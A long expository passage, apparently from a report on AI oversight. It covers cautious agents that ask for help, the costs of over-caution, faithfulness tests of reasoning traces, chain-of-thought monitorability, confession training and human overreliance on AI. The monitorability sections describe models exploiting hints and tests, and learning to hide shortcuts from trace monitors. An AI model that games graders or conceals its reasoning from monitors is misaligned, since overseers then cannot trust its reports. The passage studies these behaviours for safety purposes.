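Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that considers many possible models of the world and weighs each by how well it fits the evidence. The agent takes the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds a chosen level β, and then picks the plan with the best worst case among them:

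best plan = the π that maximises [ min over ν in M_β of V(π, ν) ]

Here π is a plan, M_β is the set of models the agent takes seriously, and V(π, ν) is the value of the plan if model ν is true. For example, an agent about to switch off an unlabelled server might give 70% weight to a model in which the server is unused, 25% to one in which it runs a test site, and 5% to one in which it supports a hospital ward. With β at 90%, the agent considers only the first two models and may switch the server off. With β at 97%, it also considers the hospital model. The agent hands over to the mentor when its own worst case looks worse than what the mentor could achieve.

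Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not cause a kind of event that has never happened before. The proof relies on the agent having models in which such an event is disastrous. Past evidence cannot rule these models out, because the event has never occurred. The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor it asks for help, while the chance that it asks at any given step falls towards zero.

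The guarantee relies on the strong assumptions that the true model of the world is among those the agent considers, the agent has unlimited computing power, and the mentor is always available. It also treats all unprecedented events alike, so it discourages harmless novelty as well as disasters. It doesn't cover any kind of harm the mentor has already caused, because that harm has a precedent.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) models an agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe as the product of its chances in each round, so small risks accumulate. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds, compared with 90% for an agent that is 99.99% safe.

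They first show that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent must either keep asking in a constant fraction of rounds or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. For cases where the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by standard methods, they give an algorithm whose rate of asking falls towards zero over time, as does the gap between its safety and the mentor's. A follow-up by Plaut and colleagues extends the approach to settings in which the agent's actions change the situations it meets later.

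The positive result requires that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent can then act alone when a situation resembles those in which it has seen the mentor take the same action, and ask when it does not. This requires a measure of similarity that reflects danger. To a real agent, a test database and a production database may differ only in one word of the address. The out-of-distribution detectors discussed earlier have a related weakness, because the features they measure do not always correspond to what matters.

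In both theories, the mentor responds before anything else happens. A real agent may wait hours for an answer, and the proofs do not show that waiting is safe, so the agent still needs a safe state or a reversible step in the meantime.

### The cost of caution

One objection to cautious defaults is that a system that stops at every doubt is useless. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* agrees that indiscriminate refusal prevents useful work, and it treats capability and safety as separate requirements that cannot substitute for each other. Anthropic's constitution also treats excessive caution as a real drawback.

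Much of the disruption from cautious defaults comes from applying them too broadly. An agent unsure about one of 200 invoices can pay the other 199 and hold that one. If it cannot tell which invoice is doubtful, it has to hold many more, so an agent that is better at telling its right decisions from its wrong ones can hold up less work and let fewer errors through. Simplex systems face the same trade-off, because a large safety margin hands control to the simple controller when there is no danger, while a small one leaves less room for measurement errors.

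A more serious objection is that stopping can shift harm from the operator to the people waiting. For example, an agency's AI system might doubt 100 benefit claims, 90 of which are genuine. A week's delay costs each genuine claimant 50 in late fees and missed bills, and a wrong payment costs the agency 400. If the agency immediately pays half of every claim, the genuine claimants can cover their most urgent bills, and their losses fall to 10 each.

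| Default during the week | Loss to genuine claimants | Loss to the agency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold every claim | 4,500 | 0 | 4,500 |
| Pay every claim in full | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Pay half of each claim | 900 | 2,000 | 2,900 |

The partial payment has the lowest total loss, but an agency that counted only its own money would hold everything. This would look cautious to the agency, since it would make no wrong payments. The cost of delay in the formula given earlier must therefore include losses to people outside the organisation, and operators should record how long people waited as well as how many errors the system avoided.

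Delays can also spread when many copies of a system follow the same default. One driverless car that stops at a dark traffic light is a nuisance, but a power cut can stop a whole fleet at once, as Waymo found in San Francisco in December 2025. Testing each car separately would miss this, because the harm comes from many cars stopping together.

A system needs a plan for when the usual reviewer does not reply. After a set time, it can contact a second person or offer the customer a telephone number. When delay is dangerous, as with a patient whose symptoms are getting worse, the system should summon help immediately by default.

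## Whether an AI's explanation gives its real reasons

A reviewer who takes over a case usually receives an explanation with it and uses that explanation to decide what to check. The word "explanation" can mean at least four different things, and each supports different conclusions about how the system reached its decision.

### Four kinds of explanation

If a bank's loan system is simple enough to read, its rules explain why it refused a loan. It might add two points for each payment the applicant missed last year and one point if debts exceed 40% of income, then refuse anyone with three points or more. An applicant with one missed payment and high debts can redo the sum and see why the system refused. The sum does not show whether the rule is good or whether the payment record is correct.

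When a model is too complex to read, software can score how much each input mattered. Researchers call this *feature attribution*. Many methods change the inputs and measure how the output changes. The scores show what the model is sensitive to, but they depend on the method. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has missed a payment or has high debts, and an applicant has both problems. The model would still refuse if only one were removed, so a method that removes one input at a time scores both as zero. The *Shapley value*, which adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the difference each one makes, scores both as one half. An applicant who saw only the Shapley scores might pay off the debts, expecting approval, and be refused again because of the missed payment.

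A language model can write a justification after it has answered. A reviewer can check it against the case file to see whether there is a good argument for the decision. But the justification came too late to have influenced the decision, and the model could often justify the opposite decision just as fluently.

A model generates its reasoning trace before its answer, and each new token depends on the text so far, so the trace can help produce the answer. That makes it better evidence of the model's reasons than a later justification, though the answer may not depend on everything in the trace and may depend on factors missing from it.

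### Faithful, plausible and valid

An explanation is *plausible* if readers find it convincing, and *faithful* if it states the factors that produced the output. Asking people to rate explanations measures only plausibility. Suppose an airline's AI agent refused a refund because the customer typed in capitals. An explanation that said so would strike most readers as absurd, but it would be far more useful to the airline than a polished paragraph about fare rules.

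*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that researchers should also check whether a trace is *valid*, meaning that its steps are sound. A trace that converts euros at the wrong rate and arrives at the wrong refund is invalid but may be faithful, and a reviewer can spot the mistake by reading it. If the model copied the answer from elsewhere in the file and then wrote a correct derivation, the trace is valid but unfaithful. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) summarises a definition by Barez and colleagues, which requires a faithful trace to be sound, to affect the answer and to be complete. Current methods often fail on all three counts.

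Ordinary training does not directly encourage either property. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) explains that reasoning training largely rewards traces that lead to correct answers, whether or not the traces validly derive those answers.

### The case for models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) argues that institutions should avoid the problem by using models that people can read. An explanation of a complex model is typically a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it imitated the first perfectly, the institution could use it instead. If it agrees with the first model on 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and a person reading an explanation can't tell whether their case is one of them. Even when the two models agree, they may rely on different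 features.

Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. When the data is a table of meaningful facts, many different models are often about equally accurate, so there is a good chance that one of them is simple. Her main example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. Some US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary tool that draws on more than 130 factors. A list of three rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences was about as accurate.

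One reply is that readable models work well only for some kinds of data. No readable model performs nearly as well as a neural network at transcribing speech or answering questions about a contract. Rudin and her colleagues have built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, such as a bird's beak with other beaks, but they still rely on a neural network to determine which parts are similar.

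London (2019) makes a different objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, that careful testing can justify relying on an opaque model. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it worked. The argument is good when the tests resemble actual use, but weaker when new kinds of cases keep arriving and nobody can tell whether the old results still apply.

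Lipton (2018) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a model with a simple form can still be unreadable, since nobody can follow a weighted sum of thousands of engineered features. A readable rule can also be unjust. For example, a rule that predicts arrests will reproduce any bias in whom the police arrest.

Rudin's argument is strongest for decisions such as loans, bail and benefits, which institutions can base on a short table of facts. It doesn't apply to a language-model agent as a whole, but it may apply to part of the agent's work. The agent could read a customer's letter and fill in the fare type, travel date and currency, and ordinary code could then apply the refund rules. Lyu and colleagues built a general version, in which a model translates a question into a program and the program computes the answer. The program is an exact account of the calculation. How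 the model translates remains opaque, but a reviewer can check three fields against a letter in a few seconds.

### Changing one factor

For everything a model does without such a program, researchers need a way to test explanations from outside. The main test changes one factor and checks whether the explanation mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the procedure for multiple-choice questions:

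1. The model answers a question, and the researcher records the answer.
2. The researcher asks the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. If the answer changes to C, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced the model.
4. A second model reads the trace and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose traces acknowledge the hint:

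faithfulness rate = influenced answers with an acknowledgment / all influenced answers

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 questions from two standard benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA, with six kinds of hint. Some hints were innocent, such as an expert's opinion, and others were improper, such as an answer taken from a grading program. According to Young, the traces acknowledged the hint in 25% of the answers it influenced for Claude and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful traces were longer than faithful ones, so a long trace is not evidence of a faithful explanation.

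If traces mention a factor in only 25% of the answers it influenced, a trace that omits the factor is weak evidence that it had no influence. Suppose a hint changes 20 of 100 answers. Five traces mention the hint and 95 do not, but 15 of those 95 answers (16%) still depended on it. Seeing no mention of the hint therefore lowers the chance that it changed the answer only from 20% to 16%. If the rate were 90%, the chance would fall to 2.4% (2 of 82).

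Chen and colleagues also found that further training that rewarded correct answers improved faithfulness modestly, but the gains levelled off. When training taught models to exploit the hints to earn rewards, the models acknowledged doing so in fewer than 2% of the traces. An operator would most want to know about this kind of habit, because it recurs in every similar case.

#### Results for more models

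Young repeated the test on 12 open models, using 498 questions and more explicit hints. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models' faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Size explained almost none of the variation. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| Hint | Influenced answers whose traces acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
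| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| An answer from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

Traces were least likely to mention social pressure, which is probably the most common of these influences in everyday use. Customers often tell an agent what answer they expect, but they rarely give it a stolen answer key.

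DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' test. Young suggests that the gap comes from more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. The rate also depends on the classifier used to judge the traces. The main classifier put the overall rate at 69.7%, while a second, which accepted many traces for key phrases alone, put it at 82.6%. For the professor hint, the rates were 53.9% and 97.3% respectively. Because a faithfulness rate depends on the model, hint and judge, operators should not treat it as a fixed property of the model.

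Models mentioned the hint much less often in their final answers than in their traces. By a rough keyword count, it appeared in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of the answers shown to users. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer, drawn from 12 open models. The models acknowledged the hint only in the trace in 55.4% of these cases and nowhere in 11.8%, so a reviewer who saw only the answers would have missed the influence about two thirds of the time.

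#### What the test leaves out

Models also write unfaithful traces when no artificial hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined mathematical solutions in which a model reached its answer through a clearly illogical step without admitting it. When the researchers showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet its own solutions in a separate session, it flagged all 13 questions where people had confirmed such a step. The researchers took this as a sign that strong models are aware of their errors. However, Claude also flagged 40 questions with no confirmed step of this kind, so the result may partly reflect a tendency to find fault.

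The test also covers only factors that a researcher thought of changing, so an effect of the customer's spelling on refunds will be missed if nobody varies the spelling. Asking the model is a poor substitute for running the test. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) asked models whether specific edits to a prompt would change their answers. Even frontier models failed on simple cases, such as one where they predicted no change but the edit changed the answer from 623 to 622. Training improved these predictions, but the researchers interpret the gains as better knowledge of the model's behaviour, which need not come from access to its causes. To find out whether the currency affected a decision, an operator should change the currency and run the case again.

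### Why an incomplete trace can still reveal errors

A trace can omit a lot and still help a reader find a mistake. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is not fully faithful, but a reader who knows that fact can still follow the calculation and spot a wrong digit.

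Researchers therefore increasingly measure *monitorability*. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute defines it as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The definition covers honest mistakes as well as misconduct. Monitorability also depends on the reader, since a reasoning trace could be faithful but full of private abbreviations that people can't understand.

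*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, gives two reasons why traces might be informative. The first is necessity. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token. A calculation that needs more steps in sequence than the layers allow has to store intermediate results in the written trace. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

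A model's written reasoning deserves more trust when the model needs it to perform well. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found such reasoning tends to be faithful. On easy tasks, some of the text may play no part in reaching the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared nine open models' reasoning traces with their internal activity and found that the two often pointed to different moments when the model settled on its answer. In the most common mismatch, the model kept writing out reasoning after its answer was fixed. A reviewer may therefore learn more from the trace of a complicated fraud investigation than from that of a simple refund, which the model may have been able to decide without writing out its reasons.

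Even for hard tasks, Korbak and colleagues claim only that some of the reasoning has to appear in the trace. Other relevant reasoning may stay in the model's activations, so a trace that shows no problems is weak evidence that there were none. They also warn that some serious harms may require little reasoning; deleting a database, for example, takes one command.

### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. Some add a factor, such as a hint, and test whether a monitor, usually another language model, can tell that the factor changed the tested model's behaviour. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and test whether the monitor can identify the one the tested model used. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on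 its tests.

The score, g-mean², in its basic form multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = share of positive cases flagged × share of negative cases cleared

A monitor that flags 80% of the programs that cheat and clears 90% of the honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches every program that cheats but clears no honest ones, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0.

In almost every setting, monitors that read reasoning traces did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning made models easier to monitor. In two large training runs, reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, did not noticeably reduce monitorability and increased it in the early stages. Scores were very low on one test of reasoning about whether to please the user, which fits Young's finding on social pressure.

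A smaller model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than an equally capable larger model that reasoned briefly. An operator could therefore choose the smaller model and accept more computation and slightly lower performance, which OpenAI calls a *monitorability tax*. Asking a follow-up question, such as whether the model had used the hint, also made monitoring easier. Most of the improvement came from reading the new reasoning trace, which revealed more than the model's direct reply.

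Random variation can distort such scores. If a hint has no effect on a question, chance will still make it look influential about half the time, and the monitor will then fail to find an influence that isn't there. To correct for this, Guan and colleagues ran each question 30 times with the added factor and 30 times without it. They used 18 runs of each kind to decide whether the factor had an effect and the other 12 to compute the score. With this correction, an apparent fall in monitorability late in one training run turned out to be noise.

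### Training pressure on the trace

Traces often reveal bad behaviour, so a developer might penalise models for traces that mention it, but this can destroy the evidence. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task succeeds 30% of the time and earns 1 point when it does, while a shortcut that fools the tests always earns 1 point. The developer deducts 1 point whenever the trace mentions a shortcut.

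| Behaviour | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 |
| Shortcut that the trace mentions | 0 |
| Shortcut that the trace does not mention | 1 |

With the penalty, an honest attempt gets more reward than a shortcut the trace mentions, so the model may improve at first. But a shortcut the trace leaves out gets the most reward, and with enough training the model is likely to learn to hide its shortcuts. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, reports an early benefit from adding a trace monitor to the training reward. With heavier training, the agents kept exploiting flaws in the tasks, but their traces stopped showing it.

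Less direct pressure may have similar effects. Korbak and colleagues mention rewards for shorter traces and rewards for attractive final answers. Rewarding the answer can also change the trace because the same model writes both. They don't recommend whether companies should show traces to users. Users who saw them could report problems, but the company might then train the traces to look presentable. However, supervising the reasoning directly might make models safer, and the researchers accept that a developer could reasonably give up a little monitorability for a large gain in safety.

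### Whether traces remain informative

The evidence from 2026 is less encouraging than OpenAI's first measurements. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that the early improvement from reinforcement learning does not always occur and depends strongly on the training data, especially its diversity.

In September OpenAI's own standard evaluations showed that GPT-6 Astra's traces contain less information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models, according to the company's safety report, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 joint paper asking developers to publish such results.

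OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) used two indirect measures of monitorability: how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how much they can control what they write in their reasoning traces. Base models that predict text better could solve problems better without a trace, as could models with some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the trace. OpenAI calls the measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable.

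A model has to write out its reasoning only when a problem takes more steps than it can do internally. If a new model can do 20 steps of a calculation internally where its predecessor could do five, a ten-step problem no longer has to leave any mark in the trace. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models consistently become able to do more steps internally as they get better at predicting text. The post also cites a press report that Astra is a *looped* transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more steps before it writes anything.

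The UK institute also found this trend when it tested frontier models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected.

Developers may be able to recover some of the lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a trace for how much it reveals about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model has none to satisfy. The researchers tried it on three models whose traces had become less informative, one after training for shorter traces, one after training against a monitor and one after fine-tuning on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three, but the researchers knew what had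 damaged each model's traces. It is less clear whether the method works as well when a stronger model simply no longer needs to write out its reasoning. An operator choosing a model today should ask for its current monitorability results.

### Accounts of what an agent did

Reviewers can also check an agent's explanation against a record of its actions. Software outside the model can log the time, inputs and result of every tool call, regardless of what the model later writes about it. A log that also recorded which backups existed would have contradicted the Replit agent's account of its database, described earlier.

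A log shows what happened but not why, and it has no entry for something the agent never did. If an agent skipped a required check of a customer's identity, the reviewer has to notice the missing entry. Software can help by comparing the log with a list of required steps. The agent has to state its assumptions, such as which of two bookings it thought the customer meant, because its actions may not reveal them.

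In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts. They argue that an account of an agent's behavior should be faithful, current and actionable enough for a competent person to decide whether to permit, halt, reverse, escalate or contest an action. Supervisors often see only the final output, when the important event was an earlier tool call or a task the agent gave to another agent. Another company may hold the relevant log. Even a perfect record is of little use to a supervisor who has neither the authority nor the technical means to intervene.

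Detailed logs also create a privacy problem. A record detailed enough to explain a medical agent's mistake will probably contain private facts about a patient. Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered records, so that a reviewer can see what the agent did without opening everything it read.

### Training models to report their own failures

Developers can train a model to report its failures separately from its answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message requests a report, which OpenAI calls a *confession*. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and lists any uncertainties and difficult judgements. A separate model scores the report only for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so admitting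 a failure does not reduce that reward. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers added the confession step to 25% of the training tasks.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model did not count reliably, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could convince a careless grader. In its report, it acknowledged that it had not met the requirement.

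Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and did not report doing so in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unreported depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would be 11% if the model broke them in 40% of cases, and 44% if it broke them in 10%.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why training might favour honest reports even when the judge is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. It then gets more reward on the task by tricking the grader. If it denies this in its report, it might also fool the report's judge half the time. But if it can point to the exact line where it cheated, the judge can easily verify this, so an honest report succeeds more than half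 the time and gets more reward than a denial. When OpenAI trained a model with a weak judge for both the task and the report, the judge became worse at detecting bad answers as the model learned to exploit it. The reports, however, became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly 100% of its failures.

Confessions are weakest where reviewers most need help, on mistakes the model doesn't recognize. When the model failed to report a violation, it had usually misunderstood an instruction or not noticed its mistake. For example, an agent that unknowingly misreads a currency will honestly report that it followed every instruction. Confessions also cover only what the model is asked to report, while a trace may reveal a problem that nobody anticipated. In tests, monitors often detected the influence of a hint or bias less well from confessions than from traces, though confessions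 improved the results in some cases. Confessions also work for answers produced without a trace, so they may remain useful if traces become less informative.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) used simpler training. It fine-tuned models on short exchanges in which the model answers a factual question, correctly or not, and then says truthfully whether the answer was right. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that this also made models more likely to admit hidden objectives in later tests. The method introduced in *Split Personality Training* instead trains a small add-on to report honestly. The add-on is switched off while the model does its main work, so training it cannot change how the model behaves.

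### What an escalation message should contain

An escalation message can draw on all of these sources, and it should keep facts that software has recorded separate from statements that the model has written. Suppose an airline's agent escalates a refund claim for a bereavement fare. A useful message might contain the following:

| Part | Example | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and deadline | Approve or refuse a €410 refund by 5 pm on Friday; the money stays on hold until then | Case software |
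| Evidence | Links to the customer's letter, the booking and the fare rule | Original records |
| Actions so far | Cancelled the return flight at 14:02; staff can restore it until midnight | Action log |
| Specific doubt | The letter gives two different travel dates | The agent |
| Assumption | The later date is the correct one | The agent |
| Not done | The attached death certificate would not open | Log, checked against the list of required steps |
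| What would change the result | With the earlier date, the rule would not allow a refund | A second run with that date |
| Confidence | The agent reports 85%; it was right in 70% of similar cases | Agent's score and checked past cases |

The specific doubt is the most important part that only the agent can provide. If the agent reported only "low confidence", the reviewer would have to search the whole file, whereas "two different travel dates" points to one line of a letter. The links let the reviewer check that line without relying on the agent's summary, which may leave out whatever misled the agent.

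The reviewer can see from the action log and the deadline what they can still change. A reviewer who doesn't know that the flight is already cancelled might refuse the refund and leave the customer with neither a seat nor the money. If the agent has sent an email or made a payment that nobody can reverse, this should appear near the top of the message.

The full trace is better as an attachment than as the message. It may run to thousands of words, many of them written after the model had settled on an answer, but it can help a reviewer who suspects an error missing from the summary. The airline should keep the original trace, because an edited version might leave out the sentence in which the agent confused the two dates.

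## How people use explanations, warnings and escalated cases

An escalation message reduces harm only if the person who receives it can use it. The reviewer needs time to examine the case, some information from sources other than the AI, the skill to recognise a mistake and the authority to change the outcome. The reviewer's mistakes also have to differ from the AI's.

Suppose an AI system gets 10 of 100 cases wrong, and a reviewer working alone would get 20 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about two cases, so the reviewer could correct about eight of the AI's 10 errors. If the reviewer's 20 errors include all 10 of the AI's, because the same cases are hard for both, the reviewer can correct none of them.

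Automation can weaken a reviewer's skill. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem among people who supervise automated industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then gets little practice but has to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation. An escalation threshold can have the same effect in an office, because reviewers receive the cases that are hardest for the AI, while the AI handles the routine ones on which new staff used to learn the job.

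A reviewer without authority may recognise an error and still be unable to correct it. A clerk who sees that an AI agent has cancelled the wrong flight may need a manager's permission to restore it, and the airline may have sold the seat by the time the manager replies.

### Explanations and the acceptance of wrong advice

Many researchers hoped that explanations would help people catch errors, since a bad reason should make a reader distrust the answer. In early experiments, people did better when an AI explained its answers, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI would have done better still by itself. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI's help. The AI was right 87% of the time, so anything that persuaded people to accept its answers would have raised their scores.

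Bansal and colleagues therefore designed a test in which people would gain little accuracy by accepting every AI answer. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. They selected questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short expert-written argument for the logic questions.

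On the beer reviews, people averaged 82% accuracy alone and 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, which was also better than the AI alone. Adding an explanation barely changed the average, at 88%. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there without help and learned to trust it less.

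The researchers also tried showing the argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Once they doubted the AI's answer, they still had to work out the right one.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that people ignored explanations because checking one took as much effort as doing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* reports five experiments in which 731 people had to find the correct exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The explanation was a line showing the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the error.

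The line made no clear difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance on mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which take a lot of effort to solve by hand. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not reduce it on those larger mazes. In a version where the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. People also overrelied less when a correct answer paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent.

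These results fit the break-even rule for escalation if the reviewer's effort and losses replace the operator's. If the reviewer loses 50 units from an error and the AI is right 90% of the time, checking is worth up to 5 units of effort. At 99%, checking is worth only up to 0.5 units. Reviewers therefore have less reason to look for the remaining errors when the AI is more accurate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

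Mazes are an unusually favourable case because people can check the AI's answer by following the route. They could do this even if the AI had found the exit in some other way, so this kind of explanation can be useful without being faithful. In a refund case, a link to the two conflicting dates in a customer's letter works much like the line in the maze, while a fluent paragraph about fare rules is more like the written directions.

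### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. Their update for generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers 420 papers. Both use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
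|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helped people, but on average people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that in the 2024 data, the combination gained 0.46 when people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses were in decision tasks, while content creation tasks showed gains. Having people review an AI's decisions is therefore among the less promising ways to combine the two.

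In the 2026 data, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people working alone. This is consistent with Bansal and colleagues, because when the AI is the stronger partner, anything that makes people accept its advice can raise their average performance. The results varied widely between experiments, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update, with small human audits.

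An operator might reasonably accept slightly lower average accuracy if a reviewer reliably caught the few errors that do serious damage. Studies of clinicians give some idea of how often reviewers catch errors.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI suggested the wrong answer. More experienced radiologists were less affected, but not immune. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations also made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

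Language models can cite sources for a clinician to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, an assistant that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and gave a final answer.

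Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. What they did when they and CORA disagreed depended heavily on the citations:

| Situation | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

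It was sensible for physicians to trust the citations, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation, compared with 66% of the others. But this trust also led them to give up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one. That is a small sample, and the wrong answers may have been more convincing for other reasons too.

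The counts also imply that CORA alone was right on 87.5% of the questions, so the physicians would have scored higher by always accepting its answer. But a physician's initial answer and CORA's were both wrong in only 44 of 736 decisions, so someone who settled every disagreement correctly would have scored 94%.

Pathologists have resisted wrong advice better in some tests. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those a pathologist adopted the error, which made their diagnosis less accurate. No patient's treatment depended on these readings. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a less favourable result. Experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI and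 moved their estimate across an important threshold, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. Time pressure did not make these wrong changes more frequent, but it appeared to make the errors larger.

### Whether stated doubt changes what people do

A system could warn people by saying how sure it is. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this in an experiment where 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person expressions of doubt, participants agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. Some participants still accepted wrong answers that came with a warning.

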